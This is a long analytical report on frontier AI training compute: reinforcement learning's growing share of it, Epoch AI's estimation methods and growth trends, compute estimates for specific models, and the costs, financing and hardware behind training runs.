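Frontier developers can keep adding tasks, so the ceilings from fixed prompt sets do not directly apply to them. Their limit may be how fast they can produce problems that are hard enough and that software can score reliably. None of these experiments measured how the gains grow when the number of tasks and steps increase together, the case that matters most for forecasting.

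### RL's share of frontier training compute

Closed developers have published ratios of RL compute between their own models, but few absolute figures. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch, xAI showed a chart, without FLOP figures, in which RL compute appeared to equal pre-training compute.

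The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 can't be converted into a total for o3 without knowing how much o1 used. If o1's RL had used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, the same share as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, then o3's would have used about 38%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's share was close to 3.75%.

Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's scores on the training tasks rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, as Cheng and colleagues note. These scores are weaker evidence than results on held-out problems would be.

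The same proportional increase in RL compute adds more to total training compute when RL already makes up a larger share of it. When RL uses 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total by only about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### Toby Ord's argument that RL returns are poor

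The philosopher Toby Ord built on this point in two essays in 2025. He argued that the rapid gains from RL came while it was still a small part of training, and that developers would have to spend more to repeat them.

He argues that RL gives a model much less information per token than pre-training does. In pre-training, the model gets a signal from every token. At a loss of 2.0, that is about 2.9 bits per token, or 23,000 bits for 8,000 tokens of text. In RL, a model may write 8,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. As tasks get longer, the compute used per bit rises.

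His other argument is based on OpenAI's charts for o1, which plotted AIME scores against RL compute and against the compute used to answer questions. Scores rose with the logarithm of compute in both cases, but about half as steeply for RL. A gain that took 100 times as much compute when answering would therefore take 10,000 times as much in RL.

The count of bits is correct but is a poor guide to their value. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts was graded only right or wrong, they carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet the model's AIME score rose by 62 points. Much of the information in web text concerns wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Rewards can also carry more than one bit. Cheng and colleagues scored code by the share of ten tests it passed, which allows eleven outcomes and up to 3.5 bits. Still, DeepSeek could get such a large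 improvement from so few bits only because pre-training had already taught the model most of what it needed.

Ord's slope argument is harder to rebut. It is based on one model and one benchmark, and the ScaleRL experiments show that a better recipe or a larger base model can change both the slope and the ceiling. But a developer can make each such improvement only once, and the same experiments support Ord's argument for the periods between improvements. In the longest run, doubling from 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours produced about a quarter of the total gain, while doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 produced a twentieth.

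Ord's argument is therefore strong when applied to prolonging RL on the same tasks with the same model, but weaker as a forecast for frontier developers, who change the model, the training recipe and the tasks along with the number of steps. RL could remain worthwhile for them at a much larger scale, but it would then require nearly as much compute as pre-training.

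## Estimates of compute for frontier models that do not disclose it

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not publish the compute used in their largest training runs, so outsiders rely on estimates, most of them made by Epoch AI. The evidence for these estimates ranges from published chip counts and training times to little more than a model's test scores.

### How outsiders estimate a run

One method counts operations, using the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

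compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s to train. Epoch AI estimated the compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by multiplying this time by the chip's peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilization (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) of 30%. It also had to assume a number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. For MedBERT, a medical model that took one V100 a week to train, the unreported format alone could change the estimate fourfold.

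Compute estimates based on chip-hours can agree closely with those based on parameters and tokens when a developer discloses enough for both. Meta reported that it trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.72 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the chip-hours, at 40% utilization, and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%.

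Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. That guess adds fairly little error. If true utilization is between 30% and 50%, assuming 40% gives an estimate at most a third too high or a fifth too low. The large errors come from guessing the number of chips or the length of the run in the hardware method, or the number of active parameters when counting operations. The hardware method can also include work on steps that the developer later discarded, unless the utilization figure allows for it.

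For many closed models, outsiders lack the inputs for either method. Epoch AI has estimated the compute of such models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by withholding known compute figures and estimating them from scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

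The largest error in that test was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated to have used 4.6 × 10²⁴. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so this procedure overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by comparing closed models only with fairly efficient ones. It also advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates are themselves based on scores.

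Compute can also be estimated roughly from training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Estimates can change substantially as new information arrives. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. A later Epoch AI table puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times as much. Epoch AI had based its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 on hardware and company statements, and that estimate changed much less, from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

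### The fivefold trend and the top-5 rule

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That rate doubles compute every 5.2 months, and total growth among the top models is about 10,000-fold. Small differences in the annual rate compound. In the 5.7 years that fivefold growth takes to reach 10,000-fold, fourfold growth would reach about 2,800-fold and sixfold growth about 28,000-fold.

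The trend covers only frontier models, which Epoch AI's database classifies as those among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The threshold therefore rises over time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was well below it. The model was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the fifth-largest language model in Epoch AI's table at the time had used about 3.0 × 10²⁵.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a closer case. When Anthropic released it in February 2025, five language models in the table had used more compute than its estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the smallest of the five had used 3.6 × 10²⁵. That gap of about 10% is much smaller than the tenfold range around the estimate, so the rule may place this model incorrectly.

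Using five as the cutoff has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In an older analysis of the ten largest models, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from 1 to 20 and found fairly stable growth rates. The choice of field and period matters more. Training compute for frontier models of all kinds, including game-playing systems and image models, grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018. Compute for language models grew much faster until about mid-2020, because they were catching up with the largest systems in other fields, and about fivefold a year afterwards.

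Compute rose about 1,600-fold between two record-setting models, GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025. That is 4.2-fold a year, somewhat slower than the fitted trend. Starting from GPT-3 lowers the rate because it used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier language model in the table. A line fitted through many models depends less on one unusual run.

Random errors in individual estimates tend to cancel when a growth trend is fitted to them, but a shared error does not. Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased for its related trend across all notable models since 2010. If the most recent frontier runs were three times as large as estimated, growth over 5.7 years would be about sixfold a year instead of fivefold.

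The rule also selects the largest models, which are not necessarily the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over those two and a half years. The fivefold trend is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train the leading model on benchmarks at a given time.

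### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has split the growth in compute into the factors of the hardware formula. The split covers frontier models of all kinds since 2018, whose compute grew 4.2-fold a year, so its total differs from the fivefold trend for language models.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | × 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
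| Training time | × 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | × 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Over five years at these rates, a developer would use about 14 times as many chips, each nearly 6 times as fast, for about 8 times as long.

The three medians multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute. Epoch AI attributes this to missing data, since it knows the chip count for some models and the training time for others. Among models where it knows all three factors, their product grew 4.3-fold a year, which agrees with the direct trend. Utilization may have added a little, perhaps 10% a year, but this estimate comes from only 22 models. Among just the five largest models at each point in time, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth.

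This breakdown helps indicate whether runs grew through more steps or larger ones, since more and faster chips mainly allow larger steps, while longer runs leave time for more steps. If the duration of a step had stayed the same, the number of steps would have grown as fast as training time, by about 50% a year, or 40% on Epoch AI's separate estimate for frontier language models since 2020. The square-root rule for batch sizes also gives about 50% a year when compute grows fivefold a year. The match may be a coincidence, and it is hard to check because few closed developers have disclosed their step counts or step durations.

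### Fewer closed models after early 2025

The dashboard showing the fivefold annual trend is dated November 2026, but at that rate, compute would have grown 10,000-fold from its January 2020 level by about September 2025. This date is approximate because both growth figures are rounded, but it is consistent with the underlying data, which contain few closed models after early 2025.

In Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, the last Anthropic model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the last closed OpenAI model is GPT-4.5, both from February 2025. The last of Google's flagship Gemini models is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Most of the language models after GPT-4.5 have parameters that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. Grok 4 is the main exception among the models trained with the most compute.

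Some estimates are missing because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. This raises their scores without any extra training compute, so the curves of score against compute no longer apply. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that each probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, based mostly on the likely size of earlier Claude models.

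A model without an estimate cannot enter the top five. If the missing runs are larger than the ones in the database, smaller models take their places and the measured trend is too low. The measured trend could also be too high, if closed developers slowed down while xAI kept increasing the size of its runs. OpenAI's largest estimated run grew tenfold in the just under two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or only about 3.2-fold a year.

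The fivefold figure is therefore well supported up to early 2025, but closer to an extrapolation since then. Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known run, which means only that it is the largest run with a public estimate.

### GPT-4 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The figure is plausible for the chips of the time. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the run would have needed 1.9 million chip-days, or 20,000 A100s for about 97 days.

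Figures from Inflection AI provide a weak check on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The company reported that Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that the stronger Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean that Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the weaker model it replaced. However, Inflection may have relied on the same reports about GPT-4 as Epoch AI.

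Epoch AI's "Speculative" label for GPT-4 probably overstates the uncertainty about its compute, because Epoch gives each model a single label, based on the most uncertain of its compute, parameter count and amount of data. Taken literally, the label would mean that the compute estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, a range from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's.

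GPT-4 also shows a problem with dating models by their release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, about seven months before its release. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. The delay would change the measured growth rate only if it shrank or grew over the years.

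Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4. At 40% of the H100's peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 100,000 H100s would need 146 days for this, and 200,000 would need 73.

It is unclear how much of Grok 4's training compute went to RL. xAI's chart appeared to show equal compute for RL and pre-training. If pre-training used the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 3 and RL used the same amount, the total would be 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would leave only 1.5 × 10²⁶ for RL, or 43% as much as pre-training. The chart and the estimate could both be right if the chart measured chip time, since chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training. They could also both be right if Grok 4's pre-training used less compute than Grok 3's whole run.

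### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the rest of the R&D budget

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published a figure for GPT-5, so Epoch AI's conclusion is based on OpenAI's incentives.

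Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning (RL). New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training far more valuable. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it required only a small fraction as much additional compute.

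Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough number from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

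The new post-training methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and post-training also requires good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

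The argument is plausible, but it comes from people outside OpenAI who are interpreting the company's motives. The break in the pattern also looks larger than it is because of the models' names. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. If it had been released under that name, training compute would have grown tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a smaller increase than in earlier generations.

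OpenAI also could not repeat the saving for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up with pre-training in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training further takes about as much compute as scaling up pre-training, so Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

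OpenAI's total R&D compute rose even as its final training run probably shrank. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. For the 2024 figure, Epoch AI doubled the reported $1 billion a year of "research compute amortization", assuming that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years.

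Spending on final training runs can fall while a developer's total compute budget grows, because final runs are a small part of that budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, or 10% of its R&D compute spending. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Halving the cost of final runs would have saved $250 million, while the whole budget was growing by $4 billion.

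Final runs made up 10% of the spending, but their share of the FLOP is probably higher. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs had achieved 40% utilization and everything else 20%, final runs would have made up 18% of the FLOP.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed two facts about the size of its training. Brockman told Stratechery that the training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI also ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that accompanied the model's release in the European Union.

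OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, the type of chip, the length of the run, the number of steps or the total FLOP. Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture.

The token figure is not very informative, because "more than 10 trillion" is the highest of only three ranges, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would also fall in it. The figure describes the size of the dataset, which can differ from the number of tokens processed if OpenAI repeated some of the text. It also excludes more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

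OpenAI gives more information elsewhere on the form. It states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the run apparently included its own pre-training. Some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, which suggests that some stage of training continued until shortly before then. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic data. Estimates of training compute normally exclude the compute used to generate such data, although it can be considerable.

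The number of GPUs allows a conditional calculation. Assume 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's Blackwell generation at 16-bit precision, running for 90 days at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Only the first number comes from OpenAI, and it is a minimum. The others are assumptions, so this calculation is not an estimate of the real run. The next table shows the result when one or more of those assumptions change.

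| Change from the base case | FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 45 days | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% utilization | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilization | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit precision, twice the peak speed | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit precision at 30% utilization | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| H100s at 16-bit precision | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the time on RL at 10% utilization | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s, 45 days, 30% utilization | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
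| 8-bit precision, 180 days, 50% utilization | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 34, although both rest on possible assumptions. Utilization affects the estimate least within its usual range, and duration and precision each have about twice the effect or more. The RL row uses a utilization in the range that Denain and Wu assume for RL.

It is safer to use the disclosure to estimate how long the run would have needed to match the compute of earlier models. With the base assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach the estimate for GPT-4.5 in 24 days and the one for Grok 4 in 58 days. If the chips were H100s, this would take 61 and 146 days. Astra therefore probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, but whether it used more than Grok 4 depends on the chips and the length of the run.

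If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run would have reached about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by Astra's release. Only the most generous combination in the table reaches that. Astra could still have exceeded it with several hundred thousand chips, which would be consistent with "more than 100,000". Alternatively, other developers may have trained larger models by then.

A FLOP figure also does not determine the number of steps. If OpenAI used a million steps in the 90-day base case, each step would take 7.8 seconds and use 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 19 times as much as the largest step of Llama 3.1 405B. If it used 300,000, each step would take 26 seconds and use more than three times as much compute as in the million-step case. Public evidence is not enough to distinguish between the two cases.

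### Models from late 2026

There is even less public data on the newest models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list that runs to 3 December 2026, includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's capability index. No recent item on the list estimates the training compute of either model, or of Claude Mythos, Gemini 4 or xAI's successors to Grok 4.

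In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI began estimating the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users combined. Such totals can set an upper limit on the compute of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A run that used all of it for 90 days at 40% utilization would take about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly nine times the estimate for Grok 4.

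## What training costs and how much hardware exists

Renting the chips for a run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, so the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4 would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

and an hour costs about $2. The same arithmetic gives about $53 million for Llama 3.1 405B. These prices cover only chip time for the final run. They leave out staff, data and all the experiments that came before.

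### Renting and owning

OpenAI's spending suggests that $2 an hour was about right for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that the company's cloud bill that year was $16 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year. (One H100-equivalent is the quantity of any chip that matches the peak speed of one H100.) If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents on average and paid $2.03 per hour for each. Because the year-end capacity is uncertain, the price could have been roughly $1.80 to $2.50.

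Rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would take the run to $900 million. Renting chips at short notice costs even more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium.

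An owner spreads the purchase price over the life of the chips. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner writes off the whole $38 billion over five years, the annual cost is $8.5 billion. If the data centre holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as many as the largest known site does today, that is $0.65 per H100-equivalent for each hour of the year. The table shows how much this hourly cost changes under different assumptions.

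| Basis | Price per hour | Cost of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Renting at the 2025 price | $2.00 | $690 million |
| Renting after a 30% rise | $2.60 | $900 million |
| Owning for five years, no interest | $0.65 | $225 million |
| Owning for five years, 8% interest | $0.79 | $275 million |
| Owning for three years, 8% interest | $1.19 | $410 million |
| Owning for five years, 8% interest, 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt | $1.32 | $460 million |

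The last row uses roughly the computing power per gigawatt of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which included older chips. It is the fairest comparison with the $2 that OpenAI paid, and it shows owning costs about two thirds as much as renting. If the owner's chips stand idle 30% of the time, every owning price in the table rises by 43%. The owner also takes the loss if better chips make the old ones worthless after three years. However, buildings and power connections outlast chips, so writing them off over five years somewhat overstates the cost of owning.

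### Final runs, research and serving users

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which excludes the cost of serving users.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) divides Anthropic's compute bill into serving paying customers, free access to Claude, and everything else, which is mostly training, research and the company's own use of Claude. For full-year 2025 figures, Epoch AI relied on reporting by The Information and calls them somewhat speculative. Epoch AI also collected the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in January 2026.

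| Company and period | R&D and internal compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
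| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic's R&D share rose while its revenue grew 14-fold. A shortage may be part of the reason, since Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

None of these accounts gives the cost of a final run. If Anthropic's final runs took the same 10% of R&D compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, they cost about $600 million in the first half of 2026. That is less than one run of Grok 4's size would cost at $2 an hour. The real share could be several times higher or lower. Some of the money also goes on runs that fail. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" (quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

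### Growth of 3.5 times a year

Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Two of its other trends provide a check. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and since 2023 the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Costs should therefore grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

times a year. The match is good, though the uncertainty in the compute trend alone, fourfold to sixfold, would allow cost growth anywhere between 2.7 and 4.0. The two trends also cover different periods, and the price trend is in constant 2025 dollars. Inflation of 3% a year would turn 3.4 into 3.5.

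The price-performance of AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. When price-performance is flat, five times as much compute costs five times as much. Rental prices can also rise while chips become better value to buy, as happened in early 2026.

AI companies' compute budgets have grown about as fast as the cost of a training run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year, it would take a slowly rising share of OpenAI's compute budget and a slowly falling share of Anthropic's.

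### Revenue, losses and commitments

The two companies can spend this much because their revenue has grown even faster. Their combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

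The ratio then fell to about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the third quarter. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blames compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the quarter would have been profitable.

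OpenAI runs larger cash deficits. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to $105 billion. In February OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, which it raised to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

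Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of deals without fixed amounts. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $100 billion in the year to September 2027, and the company has already committed to roughly 70% of that.

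Anthropic cannot easily withdraw from its compute deals, because it owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like. If demand stopped growing, Anthropic would still have to pay Google and Amazon.

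Anthropic has considerable money in reserve for the next year or two. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it expected to receive another $84.6 billion from its share offering and a private sale to business partners, assuming a price in the middle of its range of $70 to $78 a share. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept that range a week later.

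### Who bears the risk of Anthropic's buildout

Developers also use hardware that others borrow money to buy. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that programme, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

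The chips are Google's AI processors, called TPUs, and together they draw more than 1 gigawatt of power. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered equipment can secure. The debt has three classes.

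| Class | Amount | Interest rate | If Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B, with support from Broadcom |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with support from Broadcom |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

Broadcom helps make TPUs, so it profits when Anthropic uses more of them. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding and the racks sold for $10 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive that $10 billion, Broadcom would pay them the other $20 billion they were owed, and the B investors would lose everything they were still owed. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would get $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, which would cover nearly all of the $30 billion owed to the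 A1 and A2 investors.

B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 investors, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 investors are also repaid first. B investors lent their $4.5 billion against little more than Anthropic's ability to pay and the resale value of its chips.

The $15.2 billion for buildings went to five sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows money, constructs the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund completion of the buildings, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The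 debt there still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise.

Anthropic therefore got access to the hardware without paying for it in advance, but the arrangement mostly redistributed the risk rather than removing it. A collapse in demand for AI could stop Anthropic's payments, cut the resale value of the racks and shrink Broadcom's and Google's profits, all at once. Google and Amazon would lose in several ways, because they are also among Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

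### The world's chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Data centres take time to install them, so between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running, depending on whether the delay was two quarters or one. At 40% utilization, 16 million could do the arithmetic of the Grok 4 training run in about 22 hours. The world has far more hardware than any single run needs, but a run is limited by how much of it one developer can get and is willing to take away from experiments and customers.

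Epoch AI has estimated how much computing hardware five leading developers had in December 2025. The last column of the table shows how long each would have needed to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it had used all its hardware for that alone.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9 |
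| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 24 |

The five together had about 6.1 million chips, or between 38% and 51% of those in operation. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, images and biology, among other uses.

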